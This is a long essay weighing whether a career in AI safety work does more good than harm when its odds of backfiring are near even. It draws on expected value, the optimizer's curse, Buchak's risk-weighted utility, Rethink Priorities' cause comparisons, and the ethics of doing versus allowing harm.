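Defenders of AI work reply that the stakes are so high that it beats the alternative even after a heavy discount for sign risk. If success would do 1,000 times as much good as the alternative, and failure would do equally large harm, then a 51% chance of success and a 49% chance of failure still give AI work 20 times the alternative's expected value. This argument depends on the odds being better than even, because high stakes multiply the harm as much as the benefit. If the chances are reversed, the expected harm is 20 times as large as the good the alternative would do.

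The reply also assumes that the odds are the same whether the stakes are small or large. Suppose there is a 90% chance that humanity's future is short, so that a success is worth 1, and a 10% chance that it is vast, so that a success is worth 1,000. If a project has 60/40 odds of helping rather than harming in the short future but 49/51 odds in the vast one, it will help about 59% of the time. Its expected value is still about −1.8 (0.18 − 2), because the stakes in the vast future are so much larger.

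Nobody has shown that AI work is more likely to backfire when the future is vast, but it could be. For example, humans who kept control of AI and used it to settle other planets could spread factory farming there. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects are more likely to backfire in scenarios where humanity expands quickly into space, their expected value could be "massively negative".

How long a project's effects last can matter as much as its odds. The Rethink report on risk aversion modelled existential risk projects that had some chance of backfiring. Projects whose effects lasted 10,000 to 100,000 years were five to 100 times as cost-effective as the next-best options, campaigns for hens and shrimp. Those whose effects lasted 100 to 1,000 years were about as cost-effective as the hen campaigns. Both kinds of project beat malaria nets, since the hen campaigns were more than ten times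 as cost-effective as the nets. Someone who accepts Rethink's inputs but gives little weight to animals would therefore still have a reason to prefer AI work to health work, even if the AI work's effects lasted only a few centuries.

### Why nobody can know that the odds are 51/49

It takes about 10,000 tosses to show that a coin lands heads 51% of the time instead of 50%, because that is when the difference reaches twice the typical random error. For a 60% coin, about 100 tosses are enough. There haven't been 10,000 AI safety projects with known results, and people still disagree about whether the most famous one, RLHF, did more good than harm.

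The odds are therefore a judgment, and judgments in this field vary enormously. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in 10. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't rely on such forecasts. If experts can't agree on the size of the risk, they are unlikely to be able to estimate to within a percentage point the chance that one person's work will lower it.

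Uncertainty about the odds doesn't lower expected value by itself. If a researcher thinks her chance of helping is equally likely to be 41% or 61%, the average is 51%, and the project is worth as much as one with a known 51% chance. But she has little reason to trust that average. If she had thought of one more way the project could backfire and lowered both figures by two points, the expected value would have been negative. Some philosophers conclude that she should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number, a view discussed in "Choosing when no probability can be given".

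Small advantages are still worth acting on when estimates of them are as likely to be too low as too high. But the way people choose projects makes their estimates too high.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose an applicant compares 20 AI projects that are all equally likely to help or do harm, and her estimates are typically off by five percentage points. On average, the best-looking project will seem to have a 59% chance of helping. She picks it and believes its odds are about 60/40, but they are still even. It looked best only because she overestimated it the most. Statisticians call this the *optimizer's curse*.

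Projects do differ, so part of the apparent advantage is real. Suppose the true odds vary around 50% with a standard deviation of two points, while her errors still have a standard deviation of five. The true differences account for 4/(4 + 25) of the variation in her estimates, or about 14%. The best of 20 projects will appear to have odds of about 60%, ten points above even, but only 1.4 of those points are real. A careful person can therefore search through 20 projects, honestly report odds of 60/40, and end up with a project whose odds are about 51/49.

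If all her estimates are equally reliable, she should still choose the project with the highest one, because correcting them doesn't change their order. But the corrections do change how AI work compares with health work. Large trials have measured what bed nets do, so a high estimate for nets needs only a small correction, while one for AI work needs a large correction. Health estimates can also need correcting, as the failure of No Lean Season showed.

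The curse can also inflate estimates of the danger. One simulation ranked 100 imaginary threats to humanity, most of them very unlikely, using estimates that were typically wrong by a factor of 100. The top-ranked threat was typically overestimated by a factor of about 60,000. Critics replied that the simulation gave almost no chance that any threat was really likely, and that its forecasters never learned from new evidence. Several people also became worried about AI without picking it from a list. These are good reasons to reject the figure of 60,000 for AI, but the curse still applies to anyone who chose AI because it had the highest estimate.

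Self-selection makes this worse, because among people who consider a job at an AI company, those who most overestimate its benefits are the most likely to take it. An applicant should lower her estimate of the job's benefits if she learns that several careful friends considered it and turned it down.

### What it is worth to learn the sign first

When the odds are nearly even, finding out whether a project helps or harms can be worth far more than starting it. If a project has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, a researcher who begins at once can expect 2% of the value of a success. If she could learn the answer first, she would go ahead only if the project would help, so she could expect 51%.

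She can't get a perfect answer, but a poor one may be enough. The table includes the case where her investigation is right 70% of the time.

| Odds before investigating | Start at once | After an investigation that is right 70% of the time | After a perfect investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 2% | 21% | 51% |
| 60/40 | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| 90/10 | 80% | 80% | 90% |

*Expected value as a share of a success, with equal harm and benefit, if the researcher does nothing when the project looks harmful.*

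At 90/10, the imperfect investigation adds no value, because the project would still be worth doing after a discouraging answer. At 51/49, it makes the project ten times as valuable, which would justify a long delay. The student expected to have about 3.6 years to work, so a year of investigation would use up more than a quarter of his career. Even so, investigating first would give him more than seven times the expected value of starting immediately at 51/49, but only slightly more at 60/40.

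Whether an investigation can be right 70% of the time depends on the question. Nobody knows how to find out how a project will affect the next million years. But much of the doubt is about effects in the near future, and people can look for evidence about those. For example, whether safety research leads a company to release a dangerous model depends on whether the company would have released it anyway, and an applicant can look at what the company did the last few times one of its models failed a test.

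One investigation can also help many people. If 100 researchers are about to start similar work, one of them could spend a year studying whether it is likely to do harm, using 1% of the group's time that year. The commenter who noticed that the student had left out harm would similarly tell people not to start a career in AI safety until they could explain why earlier safety work did harm and how they would avoid repeating it. He thought this mattered more than adjusting the numbers in a model.

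### Karnofsky's conclusion

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that AI is probably the most important problem to work on and the one where effort achieves the most. But he doesn't think it is ahead "by orders and orders of magnitude in expectation", because it is so uncertain whether the work will do good or harm. He described the work as "51/49 on maybe the most important thing that will ever happen to humanity."

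The formula shows how both remarks can be true. If successful AI work would be 1,000 times as valuable as health work, odds of 51/49 reduce its expected value to 20 times that of health work. If it would be 100 times as valuable, the same odds reduce its expected value to only twice that of health work. Odds of 50.1/49.9, which are closer to his "50+ε%", would reduce even the thousandfold advantage to twofold.

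With a lead that small, a person's own abilities can determine which career does more good. The student assumed that a new researcher produces only 30% as much as the average one. Someone who would be an average AI researcher at best but an outstanding manager of a malaria programme could easily do more good in health. Karnofsky said he wouldn't accept an argument for giving up an incredible opportunity in global poverty or farm animal welfare to do mediocre AI work that he didn't like. He also thinks people should give a lot of weight to where they will be happy, partly because it is probably better for the community to spread out a little.

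## Risk aversion about the difference one makes

Many people would rather save 10 lives for certain than take a gamble that saves 20 on average but could cause 1,000 deaths. This kind of risk aversion can take two forms in people who want to do good. *Difference-making risk aversion* gives extra weight to the chance that one's own work achieves nothing or does harm. *Outcome risk aversion* gives extra weight to the chance that the world as a whole turns out badly, whoever causes it. Difference-making risk aversion is a strong reason to avoid AI work, while outcome risk aversion is usually a reason to do it.

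### Buchak's rule for risky choices

Risk aversion about money is easy to explain, because a second million dollars adds less to a person's happiness than the first. This explanation doesn't apply to lives, because the thousandth person saved has as much to lose as the first. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that it can be rational to refuse a favourable gamble even without such diminishing returns. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates her view with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second reserve offers 50 on average, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

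Buchak's theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, starts with the worst possible result and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight. If the results from worst to best are *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, the gamble is worth

*x*₁ + *r*(*P*₂)(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + *r*(*P*₃)(*x*₃ − *x*₂)

where *P*₂ is the chance of getting at least *x*₂, and *P*₃ the chance of getting *x*₃. The function *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance counts as only 25%, so the second reserve is worth 25 species to Sheila and she goes to the first.

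Squaring has a simple interpretation. It values a gamble as if Sheila had to play it twice and keep the worse result.

Suppose someone applies this rule to the difference she makes in an AI career, with a 60% chance of doing good worth *M* and a 40% chance of doing equal harm. The expected value is +0.2*M*. Under the squaring rule, she starts at −*M* and adds 36% (0.6 squared) of the 2*M* improvement, which gives −0.28*M*, so by this rule she should do nothing. The career beats doing nothing only if the chance of success is above about 71%, because 0.71 squared is about a half.

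| Gamble on one's own difference | Expected value | Value under the squaring rule |
|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | +0.02*M* | −0.48*M* |
| 60/40 | +0.2*M* | −0.28*M* |
| 90/10 | +0.8*M* | +0.62*M* |
| 96.4% no effect, otherwise 70/30 | +0.0144*M* | −0.021*M* |
| 96.4% no effect, otherwise 90/10 | +0.0288*M* | −0.006*M* |

The fourth row uses the odds from Rethink Priorities' default settings for a small AI project, but assumes that the harm is as large as the benefit. In Rethink's settings the harm is only 30% as large, and the result is still slightly negative, at −0.006*M*. The harm would have to be less than 3% as large as the benefit for the project to be better than doing nothing.

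The last row shows that, with squaring, a large chance of no effect can turn a good bet into a bad one, which can't happen under expected value. This is because squaring gives a small chance of success almost no weight and about doubles the weight of a small chance of harm. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction would be worth doing only if its chance of causing extinction were below about one in two trillion, which nobody could show about any real project.

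### Applying the same rule to the world

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a career has a 60% chance of raising that figure by five in a million and a 40% chance of lowering it by five in a million. On balance, the career adds one in a million, raising humanity's chance of survival to 80.0001%.

If survival is worth *V* and extinction is worth nothing, then under the squaring rule the world is worth 0.64*V* without the career and 0.6400016*V* with it. The career is worth taking, and its benefit counts 1.6 times as much as it would under expected value. If the chance of survival were below 50%, the benefit would count for less than under expected value, but it would still be positive. It is positive for any attitude to risk that Buchak's theory allows, because *r* always increases when the probability does.

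The 60/40 career therefore fails the test only when a person judges it by her own contribution rather than by how the world turns out. Her chance of doing harm affects the world only by changing humanity's overall chance of survival, and the one-in-a-million figure already includes that change. If she rejects the career because 60/40 is too close to even, she must care about what she herself contributes.

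### The argument that such a preference isn't benevolent

When people say they want to "make a difference", they usually seem to mean that they want the world to be better. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that wanting to make a difference oneself can conflict with wanting the world to be better. In one example, Jacinta sees a drowning child and jumps in before Abdullah, who is the better rescuer, because she wants to be the one who saves the child. In another, Evie has $1,000 to give away. She believes that preventing extinction has the higher expected value, but she gives to global health because her money would almost certainly achieve nothing against extinction. Greaves and colleagues think that many real donors reason like Evie.

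Their first argument is about one person's choice. Suppose a coin toss decides how good the world will be, and that person can choose between two ways of improving it.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| World if she does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| World if she chooses A | 20 | 10 |
| World if she chooses B | 10 | 30 |

A adds 10 on heads or tails. B adds nothing on heads and 30 on tails. If she squares probabilities and looks only at her own difference, A is worth 10 and B is worth 7.5, so she picks A. But A leaves the world with equal chances of 10 and 20, while B leaves it with equal chances of 10 and 30. Anyone who cared only about the world would choose B, however much they disliked risk. B *stochastically dominates* A, meaning it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any level of goodness, and a better chance of reaching some.

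B looks risky only because she ignores what it is combined with. Like insurance, B pays off when the world would otherwise be at its worst. Work against AI catastrophe is similar, because it can save the world only if the world would otherwise be lost.

The argument applies to someone who turns down the 60/40 career and does nothing, since she prefers an 80% chance of survival to an 80.0001% chance. But most people who raise the objection would turn the career down to work on bed nets. Saving children makes the world a little better even if humanity later dies out, so neither option dominates the other, and the argument doesn't show that these people are choosing badly.

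The second argument is about groups. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project or a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to half a life. A risky project saves either four lives or none, with equal chances, and if both choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed. Under the squaring rule, a safe project is worth 1.5 lives and a risky one is worth 1, so both choose safe projects, for a total value of three lives. If both had chosen risky projects, they would have saved four lives for certain.

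Well-meaning people can also get bad results because they misjudge each other's plans or disagree about the facts. But Rio and Renzo agree on everything, and talking to each other wouldn't help, because each prefers the safe project whatever the other does. Greaves and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in Rio and Renzo's preferences. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, and they claim only that such preferences aren't purely benevolent, not that they're immoral.

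AI careers could work the same way. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. If they all follow the squaring rule, they all stay away, because 60% is below the rule's 71% threshold. If they all took part, they would do a net 200 units of good on average. Their total would almost certainly be positive if their results were independent, and would be positive about 97% of the time if any two people's results had a correlation of 0.01.

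### Defences of caring about one's own difference

A defender can apply risk aversion to the total difference the group makes instead of each person's share. Greaves and colleagues agree that this solves Rio and Renzo's problem, but ask why the group should include only those two and not everyone. If it includes everyone, the preference is close to ordinary concern for the world.

Choosing for the whole field also doesn't always give AI work a positive value. At odds of 51/49, the squaring rule values the total effect of 1,000 independent workers at about +2 units, but if their effects have a correlation of 0.01, the value falls to about −39, and adding more workers wouldn't make it positive. A funder with this attitude who accepts Karnofsky's odds should therefore worry about shared mistakes even when choosing for the whole field.

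Another defence is practical. A charity can estimate how many children its nets save, but nobody can estimate how much good the whole world contains. Someone who wants the world to be better might therefore do best by choosing actions that probably help and avoiding those that might hurt. This rule is sensible when an action's results are unrelated to how things are going otherwise, but it is a poor way to decide whether to prevent catastrophes, because the benefit comes exactly when things would otherwise go badly.

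Some people value causing good as well as making it more likely. We think worse of a drunk driver who kills a child than of one who gets home safely, even if both were equally reckless. If actual results matter, a researcher who slightly lowers the risk of a disaster that would never have happened has achieved less than a doctor who saves a patient. Jacinta's behaviour shows the limit of this idea, because a person can value being the cause of a rescue so highly that the rescue goes worse.

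The preference also isn't always self-centred. If a foundation moved its whole malaria budget to a project with a one-in-a-million chance of working, many people would think it wrong to gamble away so much certain help, even though neither the money nor the credit was theirs. Rethink Priorities takes the preference seriously enough to include it in its Giving Portfolio Builder, a tool for dividing donations among causes.

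Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people who are risk averse about the difference they make want their lives to have meaning. A person who has saved hundreds of children has done something significant, while one who spent her career trying to prevent a catastrophe that was never going to happen may feel that her sacrifice was for nothing. The reply is that if she finds meaning in being benevolent, she can't get more of it from a preference that isn't benevolent. This is convincing for someone who wants only to help. But people also choose careers for their own benefit, and a researcher who would be miserable without visible results has good reason to look for work that produces them.

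### Why doing nothing gets special treatment

Someone who is risk averse about the difference she makes compares the outcome of each action with a baseline, usually what would happen if she did nothing. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, argues that this leads to paralysis. Almost any action could have bad side effects, and even a trivial one could lead to a tornado through a chain of events. Doing nothing might be just as likely to lead to one, but she gives more weight to a tornado she causes than to one she prevents.

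The problem affects bed nets too. Suppose they are certain to do one unit of good soon, but their later effects are equally likely to add or subtract 100 units. The squaring rule then values them at −49, even though they do good on average. Risk aversion about the difference one makes therefore favours health work over AI work only for someone who already has a reason to ignore later effects.

St Jules also objects that the attitude can favour whatever a person is already doing. Under the squaring rule, someone with no job should reject the 60/40 AI career, because it is worth −0.28*M*. But suppose she has the same beliefs, already has that career, and compares her options with staying in it. Moving to a health job would gain a small, certain good worth *s*, but it would also lose *M* if her AI work was going to help, or gain *M* if it was going to harm. The rule values the move at *s* −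 0.68*M*, so she should stay.

St Jules suggests several repairs. One is to treat gains and losses alike but shrink large ones, for example by applying the arctangent function, which levels off in both directions. A 51/49 AI project is then better than nothing. But if the sure alternative does one unit of good and an AI success does 1,000, the success counts for only twice as much, so the AI project needs at least a 75% chance of success to be the better choice. This version can still support health work, but mostly because it shrinks large outcomes rather than because it gives extra weight to harm. The answer also depends on how much good counts as one unit.

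### Rethink Priorities' comparison of causes

In 2023 Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities calculated how risk aversion changes the value of donations to different causes. Her health projects included the Against Malaria Foundation's bed nets and a campaign for road safety laws with about a 24% chance of success. Her animal projects included cage-free campaigns for hens, equipment to stun farmed shrimp before slaughter, and a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp ponds. She also modelled two kinds of project against existential risk in general. The riskier kind had a higher expected value, but was less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. She modelled each kind twice, once with effects lasting centuries and once with effects lasting tens of thousands of years.

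The table shows four of the attitudes she tested. The second column of figures applies a version of Buchak's theory to the difference the project makes. The third counts a lower chance of catastrophe as a difference in itself, but gives extra weight to the most pessimistic estimates of how much the project changes that chance. The last column applies Buchak's theory to the state of the world.

| Project | Expected value | Averse to failing or doing harm | Averse to doubtful effects on risk | Averse to bad worlds |
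|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, riskier, long-lasting | 100,000 | −200,000 | −130,000 | 20,000 |
| Existential risk, safer, long-lasting | 40,000 | −6,300 | 25,000 | 7,900 |
| Existential risk, riskier, shorter | 1,600 | −2,000 | −1,300 | 200 |
| Existential risk, safer, shorter | 630 | −63 | 320 | 79 |
| Shrimp, ammonia | 1,600 | 130 | 63 | 500 |
| Hens, cage-free campaigns | 1,300 | 630 | 630 | 1,300 |
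| Shrimp, stunning | 40 | 7 | 6 | 25 |
| Bed nets | 20 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Road safety laws | 20 | 7 | 8 | not tested |

*Value per $1,000, rounded and converted from the study's logarithmic scores. The expected values are in years of healthy human life. Figures are comparable only within a column.*

All four existential risk projects do worse than doing nothing once donors are moderately averse to failing or doing harm. A donor who maximises expected value would choose any chance above 1% of saving 1,000 people over saving ten for certain. A donor averse enough to require at least a 3% chance would reject every existential risk project in the study. The squaring rule is stricter still and requires 10%.

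The result is different for donors who are averse to bad worlds. For them, the existential risk projects lose value relative to bed nets by a factor of five to eight, but all are still between four and 1,000 times as valuable as the nets. In the 80% survival example, the same aversion raised the projects' relative value. The results differ partly because the study considers eight possible worlds, which also vary in how much hens and shrimp suffer, whereas the example had only survival and extinction.

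The comparison also depends on what counts as making a difference. If only averting a catastrophe counts, even the safer projects fail. If lowering the chance of one is enough, the safer projects are at least twenty times as good as bed nets despite the extra weight on pessimistic estimates, because they are likely to lower the risk and unlikely to raise it. A risk-averse person who accepts this second meaning can therefore work on AI if she finds a role with a good chance of reducing risk and little chance of backfiring.

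The study gives less support to health work than the objection requires. For donors who are averse to failing or doing harm, the hen campaigns are about 40 times better than the nets. With much lower estimates of how much hens can suffer, the campaigns are probably still better, but by less than ten times. Road safety laws have the same expected value as nets, but this kind of risk aversion cuts their value by more than half, so it also favours some global health projects over others. The study counts only direct effects, and nets would look riskier too if it included the effects of saving lives on farmed and wild animals.

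Rethink Priorities corrected the study soon after publishing it. A reader had noticed that its figure for malaria, 63 million years of healthy life lost annually, also covered several other tropical diseases, and that an estimate for malaria alone was about 46 million. The figure affected only the calculations about bad worlds. The revised results, which the table uses, also replaced scores rounded to whole powers of ten with more exact ones. Under another difference-making rule, which weights harms by their size, the safer existential risk projects scored worse than before, and the long-lasting one fell from a few hundred units below zero to about −6,300. The corrections didn't change the main conclusions, but many of the inputs are still guesses.

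### When outcome risk aversion counts against survival

The 80% survival example assumed that extinction is the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew considers what follows if another outcome could be worse. He describes four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Value | Chance | Weight under the squaring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10 billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
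| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 100 billion | about 99% | about 98% |
| Extinction within a century | 10,000 | 1% | about 2% |
| Long and miserable | −10 billion billion | 1 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million |

The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so preventing extinction has a high expected value. A donation that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 is worth about a billion happy years. But under the squaring rule, the miserable future gets 2,000 times as much weight as the happy one, and the same donation has a value of about −18 million. A donor with this attitude should prefer a charity that works towards a painless end to humanity. Pettigrew gets the same ranking with milder risk aversion, such as *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5. He doesn't recommend acting on this ranking, and says he doesn't know what to conclude.

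Outcome risk aversion makes a large difference only if a very good future is very unlikely. If the happy future is still 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but its chance is above about 1% instead of 1 in 100,000, the squaring rule favours preventing extinction. In the example with 80% survival, if some surviving futures are as bad as the others are good, preventing extinction is worthwhile under the squaring rule unless more than about 41% of surviving futures are bad. Under expected value, the threshold is 50%.

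One can also dispute the values assigned to these futures, since art, science and friendship might make a happy future better without making a miserable one worse. Pettigrew finds that with an exponent of 1.5, preventing extinction becomes the better choice if such things make the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable. With an exponent of 1.6, making it eight times as valuable still isn't enough.

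A donor could try to improve the future as well as prolong it. Pettigrew replies that the charity for ending humanity could do the same. Under the squaring rule, that charity still ranks higher even if both charities make mediocre futures nine times as likely, and happy ones 18 times as likely, relative to miserable ones. But someone choosing a career doesn't have to pick either charity. Outcome risk aversion gives her a strong reason to work on preventing the miserable future itself, for example by making it harder for a dictator to seize power with AI.

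Pettigrew also argues that even people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously on behalf of others. He imagines the leader of eight roped climbers who must decide whether to continue across a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back, and he thinks she should turn back, because a fall would injure everyone. Most people are risk-averse, so someone whose choices affect future generations should perhaps be cautious on their behalf too.

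Mogensen, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects to using this kind of deference as a reason against preventing extinction. The comparison with climbers seems weak here, since all eight climbers get home if the leader turns back, while most future people will never exist if humanity dies out. *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to Mogensen, defends the view that rational people can have almost any attitude to risk, from extreme caution to extreme boldness. If that is right, someone can rationally turn down AI work because she dislikes risk, and someone else with the same beliefs can rationally take the job.

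## Whether causing harm counts for more than failing to help

Someone who is comfortable with risk may still object to AI work because she thinks, as most people do, that wronging people is more serious than failing to help them. If she helps build a dangerous system and it kills people, she has wronged them, but if she stays out of AI and the same people die, she has only failed to help them.

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, discuss a case by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A driver is hurrying to save five people from the rising tide, and a woman is walking on the only path that will get him there in time. The path is narrow. Most people think he shouldn't run her over, even though the five will then drown. The outcomes in this case are certain, so risk aversion can't explain the judgment.

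Two principles together can explain it. Under the *doctrine of doing and allowing*, reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm. The driver would also be actively rescuing five people, so the explanation also needs the *harm-benefit asymmetry*, under which reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for giving others an equal benefit.

An AI project needs better odds of helping if causing harm gets extra weight, just as it would if the possible harm were larger. If the possible harm and benefit are equal in size, Wiblin's 60/40 odds are too low when harm counts more than one and a half times as much as benefit. If harm counts ten times as much, the project needs a 91% chance of helping.

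The distinction also separates careers that have the same odds. The malaria charity's logistics manager had a 40% chance of doing worse than the runner-up would have. If she does worse, she saves fewer children than the runner-up would have, but she hasn't killed anyone. An AI researcher whose project backfires may have helped to cause deaths. Equal odds reduced the expected value of both jobs by the same proportion, but the AI job loses more if causing harm counts for more than failing to help.

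Some philosophers deny that the distinction between causing harm and allowing it matters in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes James Rachels's example of two men who each want a young cousin dead. One drowns his cousin in the bath, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and watches. The two men seem equally wicked. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction is about what it takes to justify an act, not how wicked the person is. He argued that a person needs a right to refuse, because if others could kill her whenever they gained more than she lost, her body would belong to the community and not to her.

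### Imposing a risk without consent

In most cases, harmful AI work would only raise the chance of a disaster. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine someone who gets a dollar for rolling magic dice that are about as likely to save a life as to kill someone. They think anyone who accepts the usual principles about harm should refuse to roll.

A ban on all such risks would also forbid driving, so there must be exceptions. One is when the people at risk consent. A patient can agree to a dangerous operation, but nobody has asked the world's 8 billion people whether they agree to the development of powerful AI.

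Another exception is for acts that make each person safer. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* gives the example of a mass vaccination programme that will almost certainly do serious harm to a few people. It still seems justified if the vaccine improves each person's prospects. An AI project with 60/40 odds may be justified in the same way if it lowers each person's overall risk. But some projects lower the risk for most people and raise it for others. Research that makes AI more obedient might protect people from an AI takeover while putting a would-be dictator's opponents in greater danger. Those opponents would have a legitimate complaint even if the research lowered the average risk.

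### An engineer, a researcher and an official

An engineer trains frontier models because she hopes to gain influence over her company's safety decisions. She can foresee that the models may be dangerous. She doesn't want anyone to get hurt, and a disaster wouldn't help her gain influence, so any harm is a side effect of her plan. That makes the harm easier to justify, but people can cause harm without intending it, as when a driver accidentally kills a pedestrian. Her managers decide whether to release the models, but she knows that they intend to.

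The engineer can't excuse herself by saying that someone else would have trained the model. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an SS officer named Franz tortures a prisoner to death. Franz killed the prisoner, even though his colleague Hans would have done the same at the same moment if Franz had stayed at home. The engineer's aims are far better than Franz's, and her models may never hurt anyone, but if they do, she will have taken part in the harm.

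Suppose a safety researcher publishes a method for making models follow instructions, and a company uses it to build a stronger model. If she couldn't have foreseen this, it is hard to blame her. If the commercial use was obvious, as it arguably was with RLHF, it is less clear whether she is to blame, since she meant to prevent harm and the company made its own choice. Foot distinguishes starting a harmful sequence of events from enabling one, which means removing a barrier that would have stopped it. The unreliability of early models was arguably such a barrier. Foot treats enabling as a way of allowing harm, while Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place it between doing and allowing.

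Quinn suggested that harm may not count as one's own doing if it is remote and other people's wrongdoing causes it more directly. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of an arms trader who could sell weapons to a murderous dictator. The trader shouldn't sell, even though other dealers will supply the weapons if he refuses and the dictator will choose whom to kill. The researcher's case is different because she doesn't know who will misuse her method, and many people will use it to make AI safer. As with Franz, the fact that someone else would soon have published the method doesn't settle whether she did wrong.

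An official writes a rule that restricts chip exports, and a rival country responds by rushing its own AI programme. The official may have foreseen this, but he didn't intend it, and he gave the rival nothing to build with. If the rival would have rushed anyway, he caused no harm. This differs from Franz's case, where a second person was ready to replace the first.

The official also can't escape blame by doing nothing. Foot points out that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than merely letting someone else spoil it. Likewise, an official whose job is to protect the public may be doing harm if he ignores a danger he knows about. The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore counts most against the engineer and least against the official.

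The view that causing harm counts for more than failing to help can even be a reason to work on AI. Suppose someone poisoned a teapot this morning and now has time either to warn the person who will drink from it or to save five strangers from drowning. Jason Hanna's intuition is that she must give the warning, although she would normally have to save the five. Similarly, people who have helped to build dangerous AI may have a stronger duty to make it safe than someone who has never worked on it.

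### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the usual principles about harm would forbid almost everything people do. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. The different person who is born then affects other people's lives and the timing of later births. Over the generations, some of the people who exist because of the drive will cause fatal accidents, and others will prevent them. The driver has no reason to expect the drive to prevent more deaths than it causes. If causing a death counts for more than preventing one, he should stay at home and do as little as possible.

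They don't recommend this. They think the conclusion is absurd, so something in the usual view must be wrong.

Saving a child changes the future even more than a drive does, because everything the child and her descendants do follows from it. The argument therefore implies that we must not hand out bed nets either. Suppose a net saves one child, and its later effects cause 100 deaths and prevent 100 others. If causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, the net scores 101 for the deaths it prevents minus 200 for the deaths it causes, or −99. Someone who prefers nets to AI work because she doesn't want to cause harm needs a reply to the argument that still permits handing out nets.

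If causing harm gets no more weight than failing to help, bed nets are permitted, but AI work is then judged by its expected value, and this version of the objection no longer applies.

James Lenman defends the view that we may ignore effects that nobody can foresee. This suits the objector, because people can foresee that some AI research will speed up AI, but not what a bed net will do to distant generations. MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that anyone can draw the line sensibly. Suppose a person may ignore any harm whose probability is below a fixed threshold, and pressing a button has a chance just below it of killing someone. If she learns that the button might kill a million people instead of one, she should clearly think again. A threshold that falls as the harm grows would still count AI catastrophes, but it might also count the distant effects of bed nets.

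A rule that doesn't count harm other people choose to do would permit distributing bed nets, because most of the nets' later harms result from other people's choices. But it would also excuse the arms trader, and the engineer if someone misused her model.

*The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh 2023) responds to the paralysis argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, its answer depends on how an act changes each person's risk, judged beforehand. If causing harm gets extra weight only when an act raises someone's risk in this sense, that weight doesn't count against bed nets, because no particular person is more likely to suffer from their unpredictable effects. It also doesn't count against AI work that makes everyone safer on balance, though it may count against work that mainly speeds up AI.

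MacAskill and Mogensen reject a similar idea because of a case from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this would save more patients on board. Everyone in the town is safer with it, but MacAskill and Mogensen think the town still shouldn't use it. Safety research seems more like the vaccine than the ambulance, since nobody designs it to sacrifice one person for others. Looking at each person's risk is therefore the most convincing reply, though it doesn't justify AI work that puts some people in more danger.

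MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred answer is to **work for the distant future**. If a person's work aims to improve the whole future, its long-run effects are no longer a matter of chance, and the expected benefits may justify the harms. This would permit work against human extinction and forbid nearly everything else, including providing bed nets for their own sake, so the objection would count against global health work instead of AI work. They accept that this answer is extremely demanding. It also requires good odds. If AI work has a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing an equal amount of harm, it is no longer justified once harm counts about 4% more than benefit, and the person is back to doing nothing.

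### Taking a harmful job in order to do more good

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises people, by default, to avoid careers that directly cause significant harm, even if they seem to do more good overall. Such a job may violate people's rights, and it can damage a person's character and the reputation of her colleagues. People also tend to overestimate the benefits of a harmful job, especially when they profit from it, and a similar job without the harm is often available.

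80,000 Hours allows exceptions. Its rough impression is that many people accept a serious harm if the benefit is 100 times larger, though some would accept 10 times and others would demand more than 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times may be enough. A slightly larger benefit is not enough. The Petrie-Flom Center (2013) gives the example of a bombing raid that would kill 100 civilians as a side effect and save 101 others. The required ratio is also lower if the people harmed have consented.

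One exception is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to protect 1,200 Jewish workers. He also ran the factories inefficiently so that they would produce less.

If AI work has a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing equally large harm, its expected benefit is only 1.5 times its expected harm, which is below even the standard for side effects. With Rethink Priorities' default settings for a small AI safety project, the ratio is almost eight, because those settings make the harm from failure much smaller. 80,000 Hours also warns that its figures are for cases where people know how large the harms and benefits are, and that people should be more cautious when they are uncertain, as they are in practice.

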